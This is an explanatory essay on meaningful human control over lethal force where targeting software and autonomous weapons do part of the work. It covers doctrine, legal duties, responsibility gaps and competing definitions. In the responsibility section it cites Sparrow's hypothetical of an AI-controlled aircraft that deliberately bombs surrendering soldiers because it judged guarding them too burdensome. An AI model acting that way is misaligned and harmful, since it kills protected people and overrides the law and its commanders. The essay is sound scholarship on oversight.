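# Human judgement in lethal decisions shared with machines: what meaningful human control requires

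## What does it mean for a person to be one of several inputs to a lethal decision?

Meaningful human control is human involvement in the use of force that is substantive enough to serve the purposes people require it for. Governments, military staffs, campaigners and philosophers disagree about what that takes. The disagreement matters because weapons and targeting software now do part of the work that soldiers and intelligence analysts used to do. Some weapons select their own targets. In other cases a person still gives the order, but relies on images that software has sorted and a recommendation it has ranked. That person is one input among several, and their approval may be anything from a real decision to a formality.

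The phrase "meaningful human control" entered the debate through *Killer Robots* (2013), a paper by Article 36, a British organisation that works on the law and policy of weapons. The UK government had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. Article 36 compared that promise with a 2011 note in which the Ministry of Defence had written that an unmanned aircraft firing on its own sensors alone could be lawful, provided its control system properly assessed the legal principles. It asked the government to commit instead to meaningful human control "over individual attacks". In a later briefing for members of Parliament, Article 36 (2015) explained that control is meaningful only if it amounts to more than a person pressing a button when a computer gives the instruction. As the phrase spread, speakers dropped the words about individual attacks. UNIDIR, the United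 Nations' disarmament research institute, pointed out that listeners could then take it to mean control over weapon systems, over their critical functions or over single attacks.

The United States uses different wording. The Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to build weapons so that commanders and operators can apply "appropriate levels of human judgment" when they use force. The department kept that wording when it revised the directive, and American diplomats have made it central to their position at the UN, as CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, noted. The word "appropriate" sets no minimum level of judgement. The requirement also concerns what a weapon's design allows, so a commander could have room for judgement and never use it.

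### The targeting process

The targeting process, also called the kill chain, runs from finding a possible target to striking it and assessing the result. The 2018 edition of the American targeting doctrine, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, divides the process into six phases. A commander first sets objectives, priorities and the criteria for identifying targets, and may delegate the power to approve them. Staff then study the enemy's organisation and facilities and submit target nominations, which propose particular people or objects for attack and include the supporting evidence. After that, planners match weapons to targets, the commander decides and assigns forces, units plan and carry out the mission, and analysts assess what the strike did.

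This cycle suits targets that a staff knows about in advance. For targets that turn up during current operations, usually within the current 24-hour period, the doctrine has a quicker procedure called dynamic targeting. Its steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess; NATO (2016) adds "exploit" before "assess". Italy recorded its view in the NATO document that positive identification, the confirmation that an object is what the attacker believes it to be, belongs in the "fix" step. Identification would then already be complete when the approving officer first looks at the case.

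Software now helps with most of these steps. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) describes an early-stage example, MetaConstellation, a platform from the company Palantir that combines data from satellites, radars, acoustic detectors and social media, and runs machine-learning models that detect and track objects. At a later step, Israel's Gospel system uses drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance data to propose buildings, tunnels and other structures as targets. In the steps that follow, software can suggest which units are best placed to engage a threat and send them correctly formatted orders (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026, *Beyond Targeting*).

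Their main example is Maven Smart System, which every American combatant command had licences to use by early 2026. In 2022, 20 people in the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people during the 2003 war in Iraq. The comparison measures labour saved, but doesn't show how closely any of the 20 examined a given target. Craig Jones, who lectures on war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that AI had shortened the time between identifying a target and destroying it, and that the US-Israeli strikes on Iran would have been "almost impossible" to carry out in the same way without it. That is a scholar's estimate, but Admiral Brad Cooper made a similar point about speed in March 2026, writing that AI tools can turn hours or days of work into seconds. He added that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when.

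American doctrine is moving in the same direction. Existing rules are based on a person initiating each action. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved a revision, still unpublished, that envisages AI starting some steps under a person's supervision, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by Amoussou (2026) in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire*. A defence official told Bloomberg that the department's AI tools do not select and strike targets autonomously.

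### Autonomous weapons, decision support and the loop

The official's assurance depends on a distinction between two kinds of machine. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. Ross Coffman, a retired US lieutenant general, gave Schogol, a reporter at the military news site Task & Purpose, the example of a weapon that fires when a sensor detects movement. A decision-support system is software that gathers, ranks or interprets information for a person who makes the formal decision. Gospel and Maven are decision-support systems, however much of the preparatory work they do.

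The Department of Defense calls a weapon semi-autonomous if it engages only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not every tank of a particular model. A missile that an operator sends after one tank column is therefore semi-autonomous, while a missile that searches an area for any tank of a given model is autonomous, even if the two have the same seeker and software.

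Many writers prefer to describe the person's position relative to a "loop" of observing, deciding and acting. With a person *in the loop*, nothing happens until that person acts. With a person *on the loop*, the machine can proceed by itself while someone watches and can intervene. With a person *out of the loop*, the machine, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human involvement. The encyclopedia entry *Warfare* (2026) illustrates the three positions with a pistol, a car on cruise control and a sentry gun.

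The sentry gun also shows how the categories blur. A commander can switch it off, which looks like supervision, but may have no realistic chance of reacting before it fires. The entry therefore treats the difference between "on" and "out of" the loop as one of degree. The terminology also varies. *Warfare* calls on-the-loop systems, which an operator only supervises, "semi-autonomous", whereas the Pentagon calls them autonomous, so readers of a policy debate need to check which definition is being used.

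A larger problem is that the loop vocabulary doesn't describe the quality of the person's involvement. An officer who approves every item on a machine-made list without reading it is still in the loop. Wood and colleagues see a specific danger in software that nominates targets, because it lets people offload the choice of who might live or die even when they formally make the decision. They think weapons with limited autonomy mostly raise questions of reliability, and that criticism of one type of system will not always apply to another. This distinction is useful for testing systems, but where human judgement is concerned the types overlap more than it suggests, because a commander may launch an autonomous weapon on the basis of intelligence that software assembled.

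### Three legal duties

International humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, places duties on whoever plans or orders an attack. Distinction is the duty to attack only military targets, so a gunner may fire on an ammunition truck but not on the baker's van behind it. Proportionality is the duty to refrain when the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. A commander may not bring down an apartment block with dozens of families inside to kill one lookout on the roof. Precautions are the feasible steps an attacker must take to verify targets and spare civilians. Before bombing a warehouse, for example, a planner checks that no displaced people have moved in since the last photograph and waits until the workers have left for the day.

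Proportionality is the hardest of these to reduce to a rule. Article 36 observed that nobody can say in general where the balance lies, and that states and legal scholars disagree even on which factors belong on each side, so the decision needs a moral judgement. Errors in verification, which looks more like routine staff work, can be just as deadly. *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy* (Aftergood, 2016) quotes a Pentagon manual on the "negative strategic repercussions" that may follow when staff develop targets without due diligence.

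### Where the person's judgement enters

Suppose an officer in a headquarters has one minute to approve a strike on a building labelled "command post" on a screen. The label rests on three pieces of evidence. An image classifier, a program that sorts pictures into categories, has put a drone image of the building in the command-post category. Location data has repeatedly placed phones that analysts associate with enemy officers together at the address. An old database entry lists the building as a military headquarters.

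Each piece of evidence could have an innocent explanation. The aerials on the roof may belong to a taxi firm. There may be many phones in one place because people eat there. The army may have moved out of the building without the other side updating its records. If the label is wrong, the strike may hit a civilian building. Even if it is right, the officer still has to consider who lives next door, and whether watching for another ten minutes is feasible and would settle the doubt.

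How much the officer's judgement counts depends on where it enters the process. Officials most readily describe an arrangement in which a person approves a target nomination built by machines. Israel says that a human operator must approve any lethal or destructive action that follows from Gospel's output, and Cooper's assurance about final decisions describes a similar arrangement. If the officer in the invented case refuses, no strike takes place, at least on paper. But the officer did not choose which building to look at, which evidence to attach or how much time to allow. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect the nominating staff to pass on their analytical reasoning with each target, so that strike planners can see why it was proposed. A machine-made nomination may come with a score instead of an analyst's argument, and a minute gives the officer little time to reconstruct the reasoning.

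A person's judgement can also be one weighted signal in a fused score, which combines several sources of evidence into one estimate. Suppose the officer, instead of approving or refusing the strike, enters a rating of "doubtful". Software weights that rating, combines it with the outputs of the classifier, the phone analysis and the database, and compares the total with a threshold above which the strike goes ahead. The officer has taken part in the decision, but the building may still be hit even if the officer's doubt was justified. Whether the rating could have changed the result depends on the weights and the threshold.

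Israel's Lavender system comes close to this. Wood and colleagues, relying mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, describe it as ranking people by a risk score that combines patterns of phone calls, messaging metadata, social-media connections and frequent changes of address. None of these inputs is a human assessment of the individual. Lavender is therefore evidence that militaries combine signals to nominate people for attack, but not that any military lets a score outweigh an officer's judgement. It is easier to imagine a less dramatic case, in which an analyst's rating goes into the score early on and a colleague who never sees the rating approves the result.

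Finally, a person can set limits in advance and leave the machine to act within them. In the 1980s the United States fielded Patriot and Aegis, air-defence systems that operators can set to engage incoming missiles and aircraft automatically. In a Commons debate of June 2013, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013), a British minister relied on this form of control, saying that some defensive systems could operate automatically but that a person was always involved in setting the parameters. Article 36 had already argued that setting parameters is "clearly not sufficient" by itself, since no one imagines a weapon that operates without any parameters.

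Much then depends on how tight the limits are. The Department of Defense requires weapons to complete their engagements within a time and an area consistent with the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or obtain further input from an operator. *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons*, a June 2026 paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), calls for restrictions on the types of target and on the area, duration, situations and scale of use. The ICRC worries that users of autonomous weapons will probably not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where.

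In the invented case, the officer might authorise an armed drone to attack any command post it detects in one district during the next half hour. The officer has then made a judgement about a district, a period and a category of building, but nobody has made one about the particular building the drone attacks, unless the limits are so narrow that they could cover only that building.

Real operations can mix these arrangements. A commander might set the district and hours for an operation in the morning, and an analyst's rating might help move a building higher on the target list at noon. The officer who has one minute to consider that building in the afternoon may know nothing about either step.

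## Why should a person decide, and what does the person need in order to judge?

An officer who has one minute to decide, and doesn't know the limits and ratings that colleagues set earlier in the day, may add little to the decision. A military could conclude that the approval step wastes a minute and remove it. People who want to keep a human decision give four reasons. A person may stop unlawful or mistaken strikes. Someone should answer for a wrongful death. Killing people when no human being has considered their deaths may fail to respect them. Soldiers and officials who answer to courts and parliaments may restrain a government that is too ready to use force. All four reasons have able critics, and what the officer must do is not the same for all of them.

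### Fewer unlawful or mistaken strikes

Much of the early case for having a person decide rested on what machines couldn't do. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) argued that telling a frightened civilian from a threatening fighter requires an understanding of the intentions behind a person's behaviour, which a robot lacks. The philosopher Peter Asaro's *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (2012) showed how much interpretation the law demands, using the ICRC's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by taking a direct part in hostilities. Under that guidance, the act must be likely to harm one side's military operations, to kill or injure protected people, or to destroy protected objects. It must cause that harm directly, in one causal step, or be an integral part of an operation that does. Its purpose must also be to support one party to the conflict at the expense of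 another, which excludes a person who is only fighting off an unlawful attack.

A drone's camera might film a man on a roof making a phone call as an army convoy passes. If he is giving the convoy's position to a mortar crew, he is probably taking a direct part in the fighting, but if he is telling his sister to stay indoors, he is not. The footage would look much the same in either case.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, replied that the fair comparison is with real soldiers, who often behave badly. In *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, Arkin (2010) pointed out that a robot has no life of its own to protect, so it can hold fire until it is clear whom it faces. Future robots may have better sensors and combine more sources of information than a person could in the same time. Engineers can build them without fear or anger, and can try to avoid "scenario fulfilment",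 the tendency of people under stress to fit new information to what they already believe. Arkin thought this tendency had contributed to an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shooting down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

Arkin drew evidence about soldiers from a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office, which covered soldiers and Marines serving in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating non-combatants, by hitting or kicking them or by damaging property unnecessarily. About 17% agreed that troops should treat all non-combatants as insurgents. Soldiers with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat non-combatants as those with low levels.

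These figures cover human failings and include no measurements of machines. Arkin listed the reliable recognition of non-combatants among the "daunting problems remaining". In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant* (2013), he expected success to come slowly, in narrow kinds of situation, with machines working alongside soldiers, and he supported a moratorium in the meantime. He added that if machines came to obey the law better than people do, there might be a moral duty to use them.

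Asaro had two answers to this argument. Remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, and so removes much of the fear, without automating the decision to kill. And a machine that is good at telling civilians from fighters could advise a person instead of replacing one. The first answer works well for an officer in a headquarters, although people at a screen can also see what they expect to see. The second is weaker, because if the person overrules good advice more often than bad, the two together will kill more civilians than the machine would have killed alone. Experiments can measure how often that happens, but it can't be deduced from the nature of law. Asaro would require human review even of a machine that measurably outperformed people, so the requirement has to be justified by something other than accuracy.

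Predictions about what machines will never do also go out of date quickly, and both Human Rights Watch and Asaro were writing in 2012. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, was more careful in his *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013). He thought that a weapon set only to return fire on a traditional battlefield might comply with the law, but that the same weapon might not if it had to distinguish a civilian holding a large piece of metal from a fighter in plain clothes. Whether a person reduces mistakes therefore depends on the task and the machine, and the answer for a given task can change within a few years.

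### What a proportionality judgement demands

The argument so far has mostly been about identifying targets. Return to the building labelled "command post", and suppose that the label is correct. The duties of proportionality and precautions still apply. A family lives next door. They usually spend the evening with relatives elsewhere, but there is a one-in-three chance that the enemy staff will have moved out by then. Planners offer these options:

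| Option | Chance of destroying the command post | Expected civilian deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Large bomb now | 90% | 4 |
| Small bomb now | 70% | 1 |
| Large bomb this evening | 60% | 0 |

The 60% is the two-in-three chance that the staff are still there, multiplied by the bomb's 90% chance of success. The remaining choice, between the large bomb and the small one, is harder. The large bomb adds 20 percentage points to the chance of success but also three expected deaths, and arithmetic can't settle whether that is justified. It depends partly on what the command post is doing. If its staff are directing artillery fire onto a town, people there may die if the attack is delayed until evening. If they are organising next month's leave, it is hard to see what would justify even one death. Heyns noted that a target's value changes constantly during a conflict. It could change while the classifier's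 confidence that the building is a command post stayed at 99%.

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the protection of war victims, also requires precautions in the choice of weapon and method. An attack on a genuine command post can therefore be unlawful, even without excessive harm, if a feasible alternative would have spared the neighbours. Jakob Kellenberger, a former ICRC president whom Asaro quotes, observed that weapons used from a safe distance often leave more time to choose the target and the moment. But an officer whose screen offers only "approve" and "reject" has no obvious way to approve an attack but delay it until the evening.

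Software could make this judgement if somebody gave it a fixed rule for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, such as a maximum number of expected civilian deaths for each type of target. But that person would be setting the value of a command post, for example, before knowing what its staff were doing. Asaro argued that the law requires people to consider deliberately the loss of life and property their options may cause, and that it does not prescribe a specific calculation. Heyns made the related point that lawyers explain proportionality through ideas such as good faith, common sense and the reasonable commander.

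None of this proves that a machine couldn't choose as well as a good commander, and Heyns left open whether programmers might one day translate such ideas into code. He also reported a compromise from the legal literature, in which commanders would at first assess proportionality themselves and leave other parts of the task to the weapon. That works only if the commander's assessment still fits the facts when the weapon strikes, which it wouldn't if the family came home early.

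### Someone to hold responsible

Suppose the strike goes ahead, the neighbours die, and the army turns out to have left the building a month before. Someone should answer for this. Philosophers commonly make responsibility depend on knowledge and control, as John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza did in *Responsibility and Control* (1998). *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) draws on their work to examine who is responsible for what a learning machine does. In Matthias's version of the two conditions, people are responsible for an action only if they know the relevant facts, can decide freely, and can choose among suitable alternatives.

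With ordinary machines this causes little trouble. The manufacturer specifies how the machine will behave, and an operator who follows the manual takes over both control and responsibility. Matthias then imagined a technician steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with signals that take 20 minutes to arrive. If the vehicle falls into a hole, nobody blames the technician, who had too little control. If the vehicle instead steers itself into the hole, using software that has learned from its own camera images which terrain is easy to cross, the operator did not command it to go there, and the programmer can reply that it acted on data it gathered after landing. Matthias called such cases a responsibility gap, because it would be unfair to hold anyone responsible for the harm when nobody had enough control over what the machine did.

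A society can spread the cost of a lost vehicle through taxes or insurance, but it can't spread guilt for a massacre that way. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft under the control of an advanced AI that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There was no targeting error, and the system may have calculated that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked who could be held responsible in the pilot's place.

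The programmers may have warned the buyers that the system could attack the wrong targets. If it learns from experience, it will also do things that the programmers could neither predict nor control, and Sparrow compared blaming them to blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. As long as the weapon is merely inaccurate, the commanding officer is like a gunner who knows that some shells will land off target. Sparrow thought that once a weapon really chooses its own targets, it would be unfair to punish the officer for its choices. Punishing the machine would make sense only if it could suffer in a way that would move other people. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons is unfair either to their potential victims, for whose deaths nobody may answer, or to the officer who takes the blame.

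*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a later article in the same journal, rejects this reasoning as incoherent, arguing that Sparrow treats the weapon as making genuine decisions, which excuses the people around it, but denies that it could be responsible for those decisions. If the weapon doesn't make decisions in the full sense, the choices belong to the people who built and deployed it. This objection is a serious problem for Sparrow's scenario, in which the machine has something like beliefs and values. It is less of a problem for Matthias, whose responsibility gap requires only that people can't predict or control what the machine will do.

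A more practical answer is to name the responsible person beforehand. Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose a "blank check", by which a sufficiently senior person accepts responsibility in advance for whatever the machine does. Heyns suggested something similar, along with recording devices and a compulsory review of the footage after every lethal use. A general who had done so would have a strong motive to reject an unreliable weapon, and the bereaved would know who had accepted responsibility. But accepting blame for an event is different from causing it through one's own fault, and it is doubtful that a court should punish a general who took every reasonable care.

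Sparrow accepted that requiring a person to approve each strike would avoid the dilemma for some time, though he expected the speed of combat to push the human out eventually. He also saw that a version of the problem remains even when a person makes the final decision. His example was a fighter pilot whose display shows icons that software has already sorted into friends and enemies. If the software mislabels an icon and the pilot fires, the pilot has made the final decision but, like the officer looking at the words "command post", has relied on an earlier one that no person made.

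### The moral crumple zone

In practice, the person at the end of the process often takes the blame anyway. Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, called this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers. Elish argued that in a highly automated system, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame for a failure and so protects the technology's reputation, even though the operator may have had little control over the system's behaviour.

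In the invented case, investigators would find an approval showing the officer's name and the exact time. They would have to look much harder to find the clerk who never updated the database, the engineers who trained the classifier on too few rooftops, or the commander who allowed one minute per target. A responsibility gap can make this worse, because when there is nobody whom it would be obviously fair to blame, it is convenient to blame the person whose name is on the approval.

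Asaro had described how an organisation can create such a position. It puts a poorly trained person in front of a screen that streams a list of targets, and requires them to verify each one and press a button. Under those conditions, Asaro wrote, the person "may be no better than an automaton". We then tend to hold people less responsible for the result, though we still expect them to account for it. Asaro argued that part of the fault lies in the design, because it is irresponsible to design a system that makes such decisions likely.

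The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights has reached a similar view about AI in civilian life. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), it complained that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems. It wanted the duty to prevent harm to fall on those best able to prevent it.

However, Elish's idea can become an excuse. An officer who had ten minutes and could have opened the original images, but didn't bother, is not a crumple zone. To tell that officer from one who never had a chance, investigators need to know what each could see and do at the time. This is a good reason to define the conditions for judgement before anything goes wrong.

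### Respect for the people who may be killed

The arguments so far would be much weaker if machines made fewer mistakes than people and a general had agreed to take the blame. Asaro and Heyns both thought something would still be wrong. Asaro argued that the rights to life and to due process imply a duty not to delegate killing to an automated process. Due process is the right to have someone examine whether a rule fits one's case. Asaro held that only human reason can do this, and that no level of machine performance would make up for the absence of human reason.

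Heyns called the question of whether it is inherently wrong to let machines decide whom to kill "an overriding consideration", because if it is wrong, no gain in accuracy can justify it. The objection applies to killing enemy fighters as well as civilians. On this view, somebody has to take on the moral burden of each death as part of deliberating about it. Presenting the report in Geneva, Heyns said that "war without reflection is mechanical slaughter", according to UN News' *UN human rights expert urges global pause in creation of robots*. Sparrow had earlier argued, similarly, that we treat enemies like vermin if nobody accepts responsibility for the decision to kill them, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why.

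One objection is that people gain nothing from being killed by a human rather than a machine. A soldier may kill out of hatred or boredom, an artillery crew may never learn whom their shells hit, and a fighter killed in an ambush gets no hearing. Sparrow argued in *Robots and Respect* (2016) that autonomous weapons differ from accepted ones in the attitude they convey towards enemy combatants. In *Robots and Respect: A Response to Robert Sparrow* (2016), Jenkins and Purves called this difference illusory. They argued that if using a long-range shell is compatible with respect, so is using an autonomous weapon.

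Defenders can answer part of this by saying that people can be denied respect without knowing it. A judge who sentences defendants by tossing a coin wrongs all of them, including those who get the sentence they deserve and never hear about the coin. Similarly, a commander may owe some thought to the people a strike will kill, whether or not they ever know of it. Some defenders also accept that the argument counts against existing weapons. Heyns listed the lack of human deliberation as one reason states banned landmines, and Sparrow objected to anti-personnel mines because nobody decides whom they kill.

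Anyone who gives this reply must also condemn careless human approval. If an officer approves a hundred strikes without reading the files, nobody has thought about those deaths. Renic and Schwarz (2023) argue in *Crimes of Dispassion* that systematic killing with autonomous weapons also dehumanises the people who carry it out, as official authorisation and routine wear down their moral restraint. A long queue of machine-made nominations could plausibly have a similar effect on the person clearing it.

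Heyns's claim that respect overrides everything else is harder to accept. Suppose that a machine acting alone would kill ten civilians in a campaign, while a machine whose proposals people carefully considered would kill fifty. It would be strange to tell the families of the additional forty that their relatives died so that someone could deliberate. Respect seems to be a real reason for a human to decide, and perhaps a decisive one where the difference in deaths is small or unknown, but a large enough difference seems to outweigh it.

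### Restraint by people and institutions

Heyns also worried about the decision to go to war. People hesitate to use force because they don't want to die, to lose those they love, or to kill. Autonomous weapons weaken all three inhibitions on the side that owns them, and the public may come to see war as a question of money and diplomacy and leave it to officials. Wagner (2014), in *The Dehumanization of International Humanitarian Law*, likewise expected these weapons to make it politically easier to start or prolong a conflict.

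Critics reply that this reasoning would also count against precision bombs, drones and anything else that keeps soldiers alive. Heyns answered that reducing the risk to one's own side is different from removing it, because a conflict in which one side risks nobody is closer to one-sided killing than to war. He added, without offering an estimate, that even if each conflict caused fewer deaths, there might be more conflicts and more deaths in total.

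A person who approves strikes from a distant headquarters is in no danger, so requiring their approval does nothing to restore the fear of casualties. But it can preserve the chance that someone will refuse. Heyns noted that robots don't question their commanders, which might attract a government that wanted to use force against its own population. A person can decline an unlawful order, warn a superior or testify to an inquiry. When software such as Maven lets a small staff do the work of a large one, there are far fewer people who might notice a crime and object.

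In Arkin's survey, 45% of the soldiers and 60% of the Marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent non-combatant. Individual conscience is a weak safeguard unless the institution protects those who speak up and punishes those who don't.

Institutions in turn respond to the public. Human Rights Watch argued that autonomous weapons would probably violate the Martens Clause, an old rule of humanitarian law that appeals to the "dictates of public conscience". In *Beyond Killer Robots*, Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch (2026) analysed a survey of 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States. Respondents judged six military uses of AI that differed in whether they were lethal and in how much control a person had. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in every country. People who expected AI to be generally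 beneficial also tended to support military AI, and principled opposition to machines that kill didn't extend strongly to the other uses. A government would probably meet public resistance if it abandoned human approval altogether, but it might meet very little if it kept the approval and let it become a formality.

### The five conditions

These reasons help identify what the officer needs. Asaro wrote in 2012 that having a human in the lethal decision process is necessary but not sufficient, and that the person must also have time to deliberate, be well trained and well informed, and be accountable. Accountability is better treated as a purpose of human control than as something a person needs in order to judge, which leaves information, time and competence. Matthias's account of control adds the freedom to decide and a real choice between outcomes. The different reasons support these five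 conditions to different degrees.

| Condition | What it means for the officer | Reasons that depend on it most |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Access to the evidence behind the label, its known weaknesses, and the civilians nearby | Accuracy, responsibility, respect |
| Time | Long enough to check the evidence and compare other weapons or a later strike | Accuracy, respect |
| Competence | Knowledge of the law, the weapons and the software's typical errors | Accuracy, responsibility |
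| Freedom to refuse | No punishment or heavy pressure for saying "no" or "not yet" | Responsibility, restraint |
| Effect on the outcome | A refusal that actually stops or delays the strike | Accuracy, respect, restraint |

Freedom to refuse is easy to confuse with effect on the outcome. An officer whose refusal would stop the strike but end their own career can affect the outcome but has little freedom to refuse. Another officer may be able to enter "doubtful" safely, yet have no effect because the score that combines this entry with other inputs crosses the threshold anyway.

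The table leaves responsibility out of the last row because philosophers disagree about whether it requires a choice among alternatives. Matthias thought it did, but Fischer and Ravizza did not. In one kind of case they discuss, a man shoots someone for reasons of his own, unaware of a device that would have made him shoot if he had wavered. He never wavers, and the device does nothing. They hold him responsible because he acted on his own reasons, even though he could not have avoided the killing. Later accounts of meaningful human control took up this idea. By the same logic, an officer who studies the file and willingly approves a bad strike may share the blame even if software would have launched it anyway. But the officer's review could not have stopped that strike, and human judgement can prevent wrongful deaths only if it can change what happens.

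The Joint Committee on Human Rights applied much the same standard to automated decisions in general, and its report covers many kinds outside war. It found that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop "is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The reviewer should be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, added that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The government missed its deadline to respond to the committee, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

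An override can fail this standard badly, as the sentry gun's off switch does. Heyns considered supervisors out of the loop when the machine works too fast for them and they can't access the information it used, whatever the official description.

How fully a system must meet the conditions depends on which reasons for a human decision apply. When a ship's defences fire at an incoming missile, the target is a machine with nobody on board who is owed respect, and the crew could die if a person took a minute to deliberate. Asaro was willing to discuss exempting some missile defences from a ban for cases like this. If the radar contact might be an airliner, all the reasons for a human decision apply again, but there is no more time to make it.

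## How do the main accounts define meaningful human control?

A ship's crew with seconds to act and an officer with a minute to read a file both have some control over a weapon, but accounts of meaningful human control differ on whether either has enough. They also differ on whether to look for that control in the person who approves a strike or in the whole arrangement of people, software and rules that leads up to the approval.

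### What the person must know and do

*Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Roff and Moyes, 2016), written for diplomats at a UN meeting on autonomous weapons, starts from two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that simply pressing a button in response to a computer's prompt isn't enough, as Article 36, which Moyes runs, had already argued.

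They set out four elements of control:

- The technology is predictable, reliable and transparent, so that a user can find out why it did something.
- The user has accurate information about the intended outcome, the technology and the surroundings in which it will work.
- A person acts while that information is still current, and there is a way to intervene in time.
- People answer for what they did or failed to do, and so do the organisations that produced the system.

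These elements apply before, during and after the use of force. But Roff and Moyes insist that a person must apply legal judgement to each attack, at the tactical level where units fight. Ordering an army to clear a district doesn't by itself give a general control over the individual strikes there.

The officer with one minute does decide about a single attack, but a minute is too short to find out why the classifier assigned the label "command post", and part of the evidence is a database entry that may be years old. The approval therefore falls short on transparency and information. It is harder to say how much better the file would have to be, because Roff and Moyes ask for a "sufficient" amount of each element and regard the exact threshold as a political choice.

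In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, Horowitz and Scharre (2015) started from how soldiers, pilots and ships' crews already use force. They argued that a definition that excluded most ordinary weapons would not help explain what autonomy changes. They were criticizing a 2014 standard from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group that wants limits on military robots. The standard required a commander to have "full contextual and situational awareness" of the target area and a means of stopping the attack quickly. Horowitz and Scharre replied that soldiers have lacked such awareness since at least the invention of the catapult, and that nobody can call back a thrown rock.

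Their own definition has three requirements. Operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons. They must know enough about the target, the weapon and the situation to ensure that their actions are lawful. Designers must have tested the weapon, and operators must have trained with it, well enough for the operators to control it effectively.

Horowitz and Scharre illustrate what meaningful human control excludes by describing a person who sits in a room and presses a button to fire a weapon every time a light bulb comes on. That person knows nothing about the target. They do count it as control when a fighter pilot shoots at an aircraft beyond visual range. The pilot also depends entirely on sensors and computers for information about the target, but combines their readings with knowledge of the missile and the wider situation, and judges whether to fire.

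The officer is somewhere between the pilot and the person watching the bulb. Horowitz and Scharre allow people to rely on colleagues, so the officer need not have checked the building personally. But they assume that the colleague who made the decision is responsible for it. In the invented case, no analyst concluded that the building was a command post. The officer is relying on a decision that nobody made, and a minute is too short to make it properly, so the approval fails this test too.

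The obvious weakness of a definition drawn from existing practice is that the practice may be bad. If armies routinely gave officers one minute to review each target nominated by a machine, people would in time judge the next system by that standard. Roff and Moyes left open how far current practice should set expectations for the future.

Noel Sharkey, who chaired ICRAC, drew on psychology instead in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems* (2018). He distinguished fast, automatic reasoning from slow, deliberate reasoning. Automatic reasoning suppresses doubt, accepts suggestions and makes a coherent story out of whatever evidence is present. An observer may mistake muckrakes being loaded onto a truck for rifles, or think a man firing a gun is hostile until noticing the wolf that is hunting the man's goats. Deliberate reasoning can correct such errors, but it takes attention,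 and stress or hurry easily disrupts it. On this basis Sharkey judged five arrangements.

| Level | Arrangement | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | Ideal |
| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses which to attack | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person must approve it | Unacceptable |
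| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has limited time to veto it | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | Unacceptable |

The officer is at level 3 and so fails, however good the file is. Sharkey's reason is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output despite contrary evidence. Failing every level 3 approval seems too sweeping. An officer who spends a day investigating one machine-made nomination is at level 3, while one who picks from a list of fifty in a minute is at level 2. Sharkey partly deals with this by warning that people tend to accept the top item on a ranked list, and by requiring time, active thought and an ability to notice changes. These requirements separate good approvals from bad ones better than the levels do. But Sharkey also kept ICRAC's demand for full awareness, and the catapult is still a good objection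 to that demand. It would be a weaker objection to a demand for as much awareness as the available time and sensors allow.

### Tracking and tracing

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers from Delft University of Technology, shifted the focus from the person to the system as a whole. They pointed out that a person in the loop may be able to influence one part of a process but not the part that matters morally. Even someone who makes a real difference to the outcome may misunderstand what the machine can do or be unable to respond properly under the circumstances.

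According to the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza, people control an action if the process that leads to it responds to reasons and is their own. The process doesn't respond to reasons if, for example, someone with a severe fear of open spaces sees every reason to go out and help an injured neighbour but is unable to leave the house. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven applied this theory to a larger process, which includes the weapon, its software, its users and the procedures they follow, and arrived at two necessary conditions for meaningful human control, *tracking* and *tracing*.

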